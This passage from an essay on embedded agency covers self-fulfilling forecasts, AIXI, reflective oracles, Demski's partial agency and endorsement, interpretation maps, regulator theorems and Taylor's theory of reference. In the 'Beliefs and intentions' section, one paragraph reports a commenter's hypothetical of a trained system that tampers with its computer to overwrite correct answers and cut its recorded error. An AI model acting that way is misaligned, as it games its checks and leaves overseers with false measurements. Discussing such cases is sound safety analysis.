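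An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens. If a ticket that pays $1 if the bank fails costs 10 cents, you can profit by discovering that the bank is in trouble and buying tickets, or by buying tickets and then starting a rumor that causes a run. Rewarding people for correcting a forecast can therefore also reward them for making it wrong.

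### Universal predictors that predict themselves

Many theorems about learning assume that the truth is among the possibilities a predictor considers, a condition researchers call a grain of truth. If a predictor gives the truth a nonzero initial probability, its forecasts will approach the true probabilities as it gets more evidence. Hutter's AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, so it never considers one that contains another AIXI, which no computer could run.

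When an agent's model leaves out a possibility, we can't fix this just by adding it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two agents that each consider a set of strategies the other might be using. If the first agent's best strategy is missing from the second agent's set, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its own best strategy, which may then be missing from the first agent's set. We need sets that already include the best strategies for agents whose beliefs are based on those sets. The paper describes this as a fixed point, where the beliefs match the behavior they produce.

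One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question asks whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a certain threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which puts it exactly at the threshold, where random answers are allowed.

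Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a more direct approach called joint AIXI. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it predicts its actions and perceptions as a single sequence. They show that in a simple environment where each perception repeats the previous action, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes permanently close to certain about the next perception, although ordinary AIXI would learn the pattern.

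Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to one removes the problem in every deterministic environment, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it does in others. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output, and the missing probability is the probability that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the uncomputable actions that cause the problem.

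Meulemans and colleagues' agents also predict their own actions. They consider whole universes that contain both the agent and its environment, so learning about one can change their beliefs about the other. Suppose an agent and a stranger each have to decide whether to cooperate, and there are two equally likely universes. Both cooperate 90% of the time in the first universe, perhaps because they run similar programs, and 10% of the time in the second. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger will cooperate. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 90%, and the stranger's chance of cooperating rises to

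0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents take this into account when deciding, an approach known as evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent should instead keep using 50% because its choice has no effect on the stranger.

They also prove that a universal predictor can reason consistently about universes in which agents use that same predictor. But these agents are very different from Emmy, the embedded agent in *Embedded Agency*, because they have fixed channels for actions and perceptions and are idealizations that don't have to fit inside the world they model. Wyeth and Hutter describe unlimited computation as a serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. In an older model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is a collection of bits inside the computer that runs its universe. This is closer to Emmy's situation,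 but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Beliefs and intentions

Self-fulfilling forecasts challenge Demski's idea that a map differs from its territory because the map is the part that is selected, since choosing such a forecast also changes the territory.

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) had already discussed how learning could change only the map. Suppose a learning system can give a slightly worse answer today to make tomorrow's question much easier. Supervised learning compares each answer separately with the correct one, so today's correction discourages the sacrifice. Tomorrow's success reinforces whatever parts of the system produced tomorrow's answer, whether or not they had made the question easier. Reinforcement learning, which tracks rewards over time, could encourage the sacrifice. Demski thinks it is good that supervised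 learning does not, because we want the system to describe the world accurately, not to make the world easier to describe.

A commenter objected that supervised learning might produce a system with its own goal of reducing its recorded error. A capable enough system could tamper with the computer and replace the correct answer with its own. Another commenter thought such a complicated goal was unlikely to develop. Demski agreed that learning from each answer separately may not guarantee that a system changes only its map.

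We can extend Demski's account to the speaker's coach. If the coach treats each outcome as given and adjusts his forecast to match, he will move towards 50%. On this account, the forecast is a belief even though it affects the talk, because the coach adjusts only the forecast. If the coach also considers how his forecast affects the talk, he will prefer 0% or 100%. These forecasts are partly tools for making the talk more predictable.

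The same forecast can have different directions of fit depending on its history. Here are three ways in which someone might come to forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing:

| History of the forecast | What the process selects | Direction of fit |
|---|---|---|
| A system adjusts its forecast to match past outcomes | The forecast | Like a belief |
| A system chooses the forecast with the best score, counting its effect on the bank | The forecast and the bank's future together | Partly like a belief, partly like an intention |
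| A rival publishes the forecast to ruin the bank | The bank's future | Like an intention |

The forecast is equally accurate in each case, so we can't determine its direction of fit by comparing it with the world. We have to know why the system or the rival produced it. Demski's idea therefore still separates beliefs from intentions, though some states are both.

Demski's account is harder to apply when selection happens at two levels. Suppose each town has a bank and a forecasting firm, and each bank has a 20% chance of failing if there is no run. Every firm uses a system that adjusts its forecasts only to match outcomes. Forecasts that start low settle at 20%, and those that start high settle at 90%. If customers prefer firms with smaller errors, they will keep the firms whose high forecasts cause runs. Each system's training makes its forecast a belief, but the market has selected the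 forecasts partly for their effect on the banks. Demski's account doesn't determine which process matters more, and Shea's lever-pressing rat raised the same problem.

Millikan's theory seems clearer here because its answer depends on what the forecast's consumers are supposed to do. Bank customers withdraw their money to avoid losing it. Ruining the bank is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes, so the forecast describes the bank's future without directing anyone to bring it about. The speaker's confidence may both describe and direct, like the frog's state. If people have this kind of confidence because it helped earlier people perform well, part of its function is to produce the success it describes.

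Intentions raise a similar question because people who intend to do something usually expect to do it. Suppose you could visit a friend without saying anything hurtful, but you predict that you won't, so you stay at home. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) discusses the worry that by reasoning this way, you treat your future choices as facts about your situation and avoid responsibility for them. But ignoring a reliable prediction could hurt your friend.

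Meulemans and colleagues' agents have a self-model, which predicts what they will do, and a separate policy, which they choose because it leads to the most reward. The self-model is like a belief, and the policy is like an intention. Suppose a fault makes an agent turn left when its policy is to turn right. The agent should revise its self-model to give left turns a higher probability, but it should keep its policy if turning right is still better.

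### Predictions that depend on one's own acts

Constructive theories include the agent's actions from the start, because their predictions are about what would follow if the agent acted in a certain way. This makes the Nineveh example less puzzling. Jonah can't announce a correct probability, but he can know that the city has a 10% chance of falling if he announces at least 50%, and a 90% chance if he announces less. Both predictions remain true whatever he says. Similarly, the machine meant to predict Bob can accurately represent how he would respond to either prediction.

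This works only if the forecast is one of the acts in the agent's predictions. The speaker doesn't choose her confidence the way Jonah chooses his words. If we described her situation in a table of tests, like the robot's, the entry for "give the talk, succeed" would have to equal 0.2 plus 0.6 times itself, so it would be 0.5. If her confidence instead affected her talk the way forecasts affect Nineveh, no entry would be correct. With predictive states, we normally avoid this problem by assuming that the predictions don't affect what happens.

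These theories can also explain how a self-fulfilling belief can be false. Suppose Ana thinks strangers are unfriendly, so she is cold to them, and they are cold in return. Her experience confirms her expectations every time. But if she approached them warmly, most would be friendly. On Bickhard's theory, her belief that strangers will be unfriendly if she is cold to them is true. Her broader belief that strangers are unfriendly is false, because it also implies that they would be unfriendly if she were warm, which she never tries.

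However, predicting what would happen if an agent acted is different from predicting whether it will act. The robot's table gives the probability of a touch if the robot reaches, but not the probability that it will reach. Meulemans and colleagues' self-model does predict the agent's own actions. By combining the two, we could construct a representation of both the agent's surroundings and the agent as a source of actions. This representation would still leave out most of what happens inside the agent.

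An agent also can't calculate the probability of an outcome given an action it is certain not to take, because that means dividing by the action's probability, which is zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require their agents to give every possible action a positive probability. But as the cosmic ray example shows, an agent can do this and still be mistaken about why an action would turn out badly.

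A constructive theorist would say that the agent in the five-and-ten problem is wrong about the $10 bill, because it would get $10 if it took the bill. The agent proves that if it takes the bill, it gets nothing, but this is true only in the logician's sense of "if", which doesn't require any connection between the two. Bickhard's theory therefore needs the ordinary sense of "would". But if the agent's program guarantees that it will take the $5, we have to imagine either a different program or a program that does something it can't do. *Embedded Agency* treats how to reason about such cases as an open problem, and constructive theories need a solution if they define an embedded agent's beliefs by what would happen if it acted differently.

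## Deciding when a physical system has beliefs

In the world of ten switches, we declared that three of the switches were an agent's memory. Suppose you have a complete record of how all ten change over time, with no mention of an agent. Nothing in the record labels those three switches as a memory or specifies what they are about. To find beliefs in this world, you need a way to choose which part of it holds them and to match that part's states with possible beliefs.

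Most proposals describe how an outside observer could decide whether a physical system has beliefs. They all leave the observer some choices, so we also need to ask how much of the result depends on those choices rather than on the system.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine, by which they mean anything whose state changes in response to inputs. To interpret the machine, we choose

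1. a model of some hidden part of the world, which specifies how that part changes and how it produces the machine's inputs
2. an interpretation map, which gives each state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden part.

The interpretation maps each of the machine's states to a probability distribution that represents its beliefs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one we would get by updating the old state's distribution on that input using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

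The simplest interesting machine has two states. Imagine a switch that moves up when a sensor signals "light" and down when it signals "dark". Our model is that the sensor correctly reports whether a lamp is on, and that after each report there is a 1 in 4 chance that someone flips the lamp. Our map is:

| Position of the switch | Probability that the lamp is on now |
|---|---|
| Up | 75% |
| Down | 25% |

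Suppose the switch is up and the sensor signals "dark". The lamp was off at that moment, and there is a 1 in 4 chance that someone has turned it on since, so the probability that it is on should now be 25%. The switch moves down, and the map assigns that position a probability of 25%. If the sensor signals "light" instead, the probability should be 75%, and the switch stays up. The same reasoning works when the switch starts down, so the interpretation is consistent.

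The interpretation fails if we keep the map but change the model so that the lamp never changes and the sensor is right 75% of the time. If the switch is up and the sensor signals "light" again, the probability that the lamp is on should rise from 75% to 90%. But the switch can't accumulate evidence, so it stays up, which still means 75% under the map. A machine that stored the number of "light" signals minus the number of "dark" ones could hold these beliefs. Virgo and colleagues describe a similar machine that works out which of two biased coins is producing its inputs.

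The test therefore excludes some interpretations but leaves many others. If the chance of a flip is 1 in 10, we can consistently interpret "up" as 90%. We could also say that the switch has beliefs about a door that lets in light, or give both positions a probability of 50% and assume that the signals have nothing to do with the lamp. We can't tell from the switch's behavior which interpretation is right. Virgo and colleagues suggest that we might learn this from a wider context, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. A teleosemantic theorist would start with that context.

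The choice of interpretation also affects whether the switch is mistaken. If we move it to a room where someone flips the lamp 9 times out of 10, the beliefs it has under our original interpretation still follow Bayes' rule but are badly wrong. Under an interpretation that assumes frequent flips, its beliefs are right.

The test is also too strict in one way. Suppose the switch occasionally sticks, so that it might be in either position after any signal. The probability should be 25% after a "dark" signal and 75% after a "light" one, whatever the switch does, so both positions would have to mean both 25% and 75%. Only an interpretation that gives both positions the same meaning can pass. Virgo and colleagues show that this is true of any finite machine in which every change of state is possible, however rare some of the changes are. Brains and real switches are never perfectly reliable, so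 we would need a test for approximate updating, which the paper proposes as future work.

### What a successful regulator believes

The classical good regulator theorem didn't show that a regulator has any information about what it regulates. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use interpretation maps to prove a different version. They represent a belief as a set of states that the environment might be in, instead of using probabilities.

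Suppose we want a thermostat to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on if the temperature is 19 or below, turns it off if the temperature is 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the temperature rises to 22, falls back to 19, and so on forever.

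The pairs of heater setting and temperature in this cycle form what the paper calls a regulating set, R. The system never leaves R once it is inside, and every pair in R is acceptable to us. If x is a state of the agent and y a state of the environment, we can define the agent's beliefs in state x as

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

or in other words, all the environmental states that go with x in the regulating set. When the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. When it is off, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22.

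The thermostat's beliefs change sensibly with each reading. With the heater on, it should expect a temperature of 20, 21 or 22 at the next step. If the reading is 22, it should conclude that the temperature is 22. It then turns the heater off, and its belief becomes "20, 21 or 22", which is true but less specific. The theory allows an agent to forget details in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that its evidence leaves open.

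According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having beliefs that update like this and that always imply its goal is satisfied. The theorem applies to a thermostat and to an animal regulating its body temperature, and in both cases the beliefs are about the environment. Unlike a related result in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), it doesn't require the agent to observe its whole environment. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

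The observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. The last choice means choosing a regulating set, and there may be several. The largest one for our thermostat includes every temperature from 19 to 24 degrees when the heater is on. Suppose someone lights a fire, and the room reaches 23 degrees with the heater on. The thermostat's belief is then false if we chose the smaller set and true if we chose the larger one.

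### Attributing goals and beliefs together

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop a mathematical version for an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, but not what is inside it.

The observer imagines a teleo-environment, which receives the system's actions, sends it inputs, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't detect. If the system's behavior maximizes the chance of at least one success, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting to succeed there, regardless of what its real environment is.

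The system's beliefs don't always update in the usual way. For example, suppose a sailor is lost at night. There is a 90% chance that the only nearby ship is to the east and has already received her distress call. Otherwise, the only nearby ship is to the west and has not received it. She can't receive a reply, and she has one flare, which a ship will see only if she fires in its direction. Firing west guarantees that a ship is alerted, either by the call if it is to the east or by the flare if it is to the west, while firing east leaves a 10% chance that no ship is alerted. So she fires west, as if she were sure that the ship was there.

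McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always attribute beliefs that update on the system's inputs and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. In the sailor's case, it gives a 100% probability that the ship is to the west. We can also attribute to her the ordinary belief that the ship is probably to the east if we change her goal slightly, so that only the first success counts. Her behavior is the same either way, so we can't tell from it which combination of belief and goal is hers.

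These results assume the system has unlimited memory. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Her best strategy is to turn off with 50% probability at each exit, which works 25% of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, we can't interpret the best strategy as having beliefs that update by value-laden filtering.

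They also prove that any deterministic behavior is the single best behavior in some teleo-environment, such as one where doing anything else makes success impossible. A clock, for example, behaves as if it believed that missing one tick would make success impossible. So showing that a system's behavior is the best way to achieve some goal isn't enough to show that the system is an agent.

### Treating someone else's state as a belief

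Demski's theory of meaning relies on the idea that some process optimizes a symbol to be accurate. He later tried to explain what it takes for an observer to see something in this way, using a relation he calls endorsement. Let P1 be the observer's probabilities and P2 those of someone else. P1 endorses P2 about X if

P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p

This means that if the observer learned that the other person gave X a probability of p, the observer would give X the same probability. The quotation marks show that the other person's belief is an event in the observer's world, such as a remark or a brain state, which the observer has to translate into a probability.

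In Demski's example, Alice and Bob know that a coin has been tossed, and only Bob sees how it landed. Suppose the light is poor, so he ends up 90% confident in either heads or tails, and Alice thinks he is right nine times out of ten. If she learns that he is 90% confident in heads, her own probability for heads should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

so she endorses his belief. If she thought he was right only six times out of ten, she would arrive at 60%. She could still learn something from him, but she wouldn't endorse him. Bob doesn't endorse Alice's belief either, because learning that she is at 50% doesn't change his mind. This gives endorsement a direction, which mutual information lacks.

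Demski extends the idea to choices. Suppose you want to get to the airport and don't know the way, but a friend does. If you would turn left on learning that she turned left, you endorse her choice as a way of getting to the airport. More generally, an observer endorses a system's choices as aiming at a goal if the observer would copy them to pursue that goal. Demski proposes that seeing something as an agent amounts to endorsing its choices in this sense.

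One reader objected that a good chess player wouldn't endorse a beginner's moves, although the beginner is clearly an agent. Another pointed out that children are agents even though adults do most things better. Demski answered that we can judge beginners and children from the point of view of someone who has less information or less time to think. An adult who didn't know where the toys were might well copy a child who was looking for one. This seems reasonable, but the observer then also has to choose how much information or time to assume.

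Demski also wanted to compare how much an observer trusts different people. If Alice would still copy Carol after learning what Bob chose, but wouldn't copy Bob after learning what Carol chose, she trusts Carol more. He expected this relation to be transitive, so that if Alice trusts Carol more than Bob and Bob more than Dan, she also trusts Carol more than Dan. A commenter gave a counterexample. Everyone has to guess a hidden coin toss by choosing 0 or 1. Bob is right 75% of the time and Carol 99% of the time. Dan chooses 1 if Carol is wrong and 0 if she is right, without looking at the coin.

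| Whose choices Alice knows | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Bob's and Dan's | Copy Bob, because Dan's choice tells her nothing about the coin |
| Carol's and Bob's | Copy Carol, who is right 97% of the time when they disagree |
| Carol's and Dan's | Copy Carol if Dan chose 0, and do the opposite if he chose 1 |

Alice should copy Carol regardless of what Bob chose, and copy Bob regardless of what Dan chose, but whether she should copy Carol depends on what Dan chose. The commenter suspected that such cases will exist whenever one source can carry information about another. If so, we can't rank sources on a single scale of trust, because the value of Carol's choice depends on what else Alice knows.

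### Free energy and selected functions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a different way to identify a system and its beliefs. His free energy principle applies to systems with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates the inside from the outside. If you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A bacterium's membrane is roughly such a boundary. Unlike a drop of ink in water, which soon loses its boundary, a bacterium maintains its own partly by acting on its surroundings.

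According to Friston, if such a system settles permanently into a range of states, its inner states will appear to model the world outside. The system will also appear to minimize free energy, a statistical measure of how unlikely its present sensory states are, given its past.

In *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, Mann and Pain (2022) argue that any system that meets Friston's conditions also has a function in Millikan's sense. For Millikan, a thing has a function only if it has ancestors whose effects explain why it exists. Mann and Pain propose to count the earlier stages of a single bacterium as the ancestors of its present stage. Those earlier stages acted on their surroundings in ways that kept the bacterium alive, so acting in these ways is now its function.

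We can then divide the bacterium into the parts that Millikan's theory needs. Its sensory states are the producer, its inner states are the signal, and the states that act on the world are the consumer. An inner state represents whatever has to be true outside for the resulting action to keep the bacterium alive. For example, a state that makes the bacterium swim south might represent danger to the north.

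Requiring a model to have a function matters because Friston's basic notion of a model is very undemanding. Mann and Pain point out that drivers tend to wear coats when it rains and also have more accidents then. We could therefore define a rule that turns the locations of drivers in coats into probabilities of crashes in those places. In this sense, the drivers in coats model the crashes, although neither affects the other. The function requirement excludes this case because the coats don't have the function of matching crashes.

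Mann and Pain accept a reviewer's criticism that they stretch Millikan's notion of function almost too far. They say that at worst their argument is conditional: if things can get functions just by persisting, then systems that meet Friston's conditions have functions. Shea would accept that things can get functions this way, since he allows an outcome to be stabilized because it keeps an organism alive. Garson would reject it, because it could imply that hard rocks have the function of being hard.

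### Whether beliefs come too cheaply

An obvious objection to the outside views is that they imply almost everything has beliefs, and endorsement has the same problem. In the table of storms and barometer readings, there is a 50% chance of a storm when the reading is low. If we translate a low reading as "there is a 50% chance of a storm", anyone who accepts the table will endorse the barometer. But if we translate a storm as "there is an 80% chance that the barometer is low", they will endorse the storm too, and the storm will count as having beliefs about the barometer. Endorsement therefore shows which one represents the other only if something has already fixed the translation.

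| Account | What the observer chooses | A belief that comes cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation maps | A hidden variable, a model and a map | The switch always gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on |
| The 2025 regulator theorem | A boundary, a goal and a regulating set | A doorstop believes that the door is safely open |
| Teleo-environments | A goal and an imagined environment | A clock believes that missing a tick would ruin everything |
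| Endorsement | The observer's own beliefs and a translation | A storm has beliefs about a barometer |
| Friston's basic notion of a model | A rule that turns states into probabilities | Drivers in coats model car crashes |

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief can never change. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They accept that the theorem applies to both, but think it isn't necessarily a good idea to take the doorstop's belief seriously.

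Requiring a system's beliefs to depend on its inputs would exclude the doorstop, but not the thermostat or the storm. We could also require that an interpretation help us predict the system, much as structural optimization requires a purpose to shorten a thing's description. If we already know that a clock ticks, saying that it is afraid to miss a tick doesn't help us predict it. McGregor and colleagues agree that some attributions are more useful than others, but say that their theory cannot rank them. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute.

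Virgo and colleagues also suggest that the goal could be based on biology. For an organism, the acceptable states might be all those in which it still exists. This is close to Bickhard's account of function. The observer would no longer choose the goal, but would still choose the boundary and the regulating set. A history of selection or training could remove more of the observer's choices. For example, if designers built our thermostat to follow the smaller temperature cycle, we would have a reason to say it is wrong when the heater is on at 23 degrees.

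The objection therefore doesn't show that the maps are useless. Whether a machine's states can be consistently mapped to certain beliefs is a fact about the machine, as the switch's failure to accumulate evidence shows. But a consistent map isn't enough to give a state content.

Relying on an observer to explain beliefs also risks a regress. Someone who interprets a thermostat already has beliefs and goals. If those also depended on an observer, a second observer would have to interpret the first, and so on. This is the same problem as the homunculus fallacy, except that the interpreter is outside the head.

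### Starting from the agent

Jessica Taylor, who writes about the philosophy of agency, starts with an agent that can observe, make conjectures and act, and asks what physics means to that agent, rather than starting with physics and looking for agents in it. In her account, a conjecture gets its meaning from what the agent could do and observe to refute it.

She builds up from simple conjectures to physics:

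1. "If I press this button, I will hear a bell" is a conjecture about the agent's own action. The agent can refute it by pressing the button and hearing nothing.
2. "If someone strikes this match, it will light" is a conjecture about causes. An agent that is able to strike the match can test it, so Taylor explains causation by what agents can do.
3. A law of gravity predicts what a camera will record when an object falls from any height the agent chooses. The agent can try to find a height for which the prediction is wrong.
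4. "I run on this computer" is a conjecture about the agent itself. It is false if the agent could ever see or do one thing while the computer registers or does another.

An agent can't treat "I will turn left" as a law, because it can refute this at will by turning right. It can't in the same way refute the conjecture that it runs on a certain computer. To do that, it would have to calculate what the computer will do at noon and then do something else. But the agent is running on that computer, so by the time it has simulated everything up to noon, noon has passed.

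A faster computer could try to tell the agent what it will do, but the agent's action may depend on what it hears, as with the man who always did the opposite of the prediction he was shown. Taylor hasn't proved that an agent can consistently believe both that it chooses freely and that it runs on a machine that follows fixed rules, but she finds none of the contradictions she looks for. She suggests that if the two beliefs are compatible, it is because the agent can't know its action before taking it.

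Her approach makes it easy for an agent to identify itself. If you are lost in an amusement park, you can still point to yourself and to the Ferris wheel, even if you don't know where you are relative to the entrance. Similarly, an agent can refer to things around it without first finding itself in a complete description of the universe.

A commenter objected with a thought experiment about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. If intelligent creatures evolved in the grid and talked to one another about their surroundings, we could explain everything they did from outside by the rules. If some of them claimed that their point of view was a basic part of reality, we would know that they were confused. The commenter asked why we should think that our own point of view is a basic part of reality.

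Taylor replied that we start with only a grid of cells that are on or off, and that to find creatures in it that refer to things, we have to use ideas like reference and imagination, which we know from our own case. This is a good point about how we find the creatures, but it doesn't show that agents are more basic than physics, just as using our eyes to learn about dinosaurs doesn't show that human eyes existed before dinosaurs.

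Taylor accepts that her account so far is close to solipsism, since it contains only one agent and doesn't yet explain what it would mean for there to be others. To recognize another agent, the first would need something like an interpretation map or endorsement. It could then be the observer that theories using those ideas assume, but it would face the same choices as any other observer.

### Things that nobody can refer to

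Some critics replied that Taylor had only found limits on what we can refer to, and that the world might contain things beyond those limits. Taylor argues that this reply refutes itself, because anyone who says "there are things that cannot be referred to" is already referring to them.

Taylor accepts that there are things we have no concept of yet. Someone in the Middle Ages had no concept of cesium but could have talked about "whatever people will discover in the next thousand years". This phrase is vague, but it connects cesium with the speaker through a definite stretch of time. She thinks the phrase "things that cannot be referred to" provides no such connection to anyone.

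*Referencing the Unreferencable* replies that whether something can be referred to depends on the agent. If the universe consisted of two boxes that never affected each other, people in each box could refer to the things around them but not to things in the other box.

But then the first agent seems unable to say so. The essay therefore distinguishes two kinds of reference. In one example, an artificial person and an artificial dog live in a sealed simulation while a programmer and a manager watch from outside. The artificial person can refer to the dog by seeing it, but can't refer to the programmer that way. It can still imagine a world in which someone like itself lives in a simulation that a programmer built, and the manager would recognize the imagined programmer as standing for the real one. The essay calls this reference by analogy and acknowledges that it may not pick out one person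 if there are two programmers.

A commenter objected that this only works by switching between two meanings of "refer", and that Taylor's argument succeeds if we keep to one. But the argument succeeds only if the meaning we keep covers every possible way of talking about something. If referring to something requires perceiving it or its effects, the artificial person can truly say that there are things it can't refer to, because it talks about them by analogy.

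Another reply is that we can name a class without being able to name its members. There are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so it seems most real numbers cannot have their own names. Yet we can talk about all of them at once as "the numbers without names".

This example is less straightforward than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, standard set theory can't define what it means for a number to be definable in it. We therefore can't use it to state that some numbers are undefinable in it, though we can use a stronger theory to state this about a weaker one. Definability is relative to a theory, much as reference is relative to an agent in the example of the boxes.

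Taylor answered that a class's name means something to an agent only if the class is also connected with what that agent can observe or do. She added that we seem to be referring to a particular thing when we say that an entity with certain properties exists but nobody can refer to it. But you can say that someone in a crowd has a birthday today without having anyone in mind, and your statement is true if at least one person does. Similarly, we can say that there is something nobody can refer to without referring to any particular thing.

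Her argument therefore doesn't show that we can refer to everything, although she may be right that claims about what we can't refer to need some connection with our experience. An embedded agent like Emmy has such a connection, because events sometimes surprise her in ways her model can't explain. Emmy can't list everything her model leaves out, but she can represent that it leaves something out and reserve some probability for outcomes she can't yet describe.
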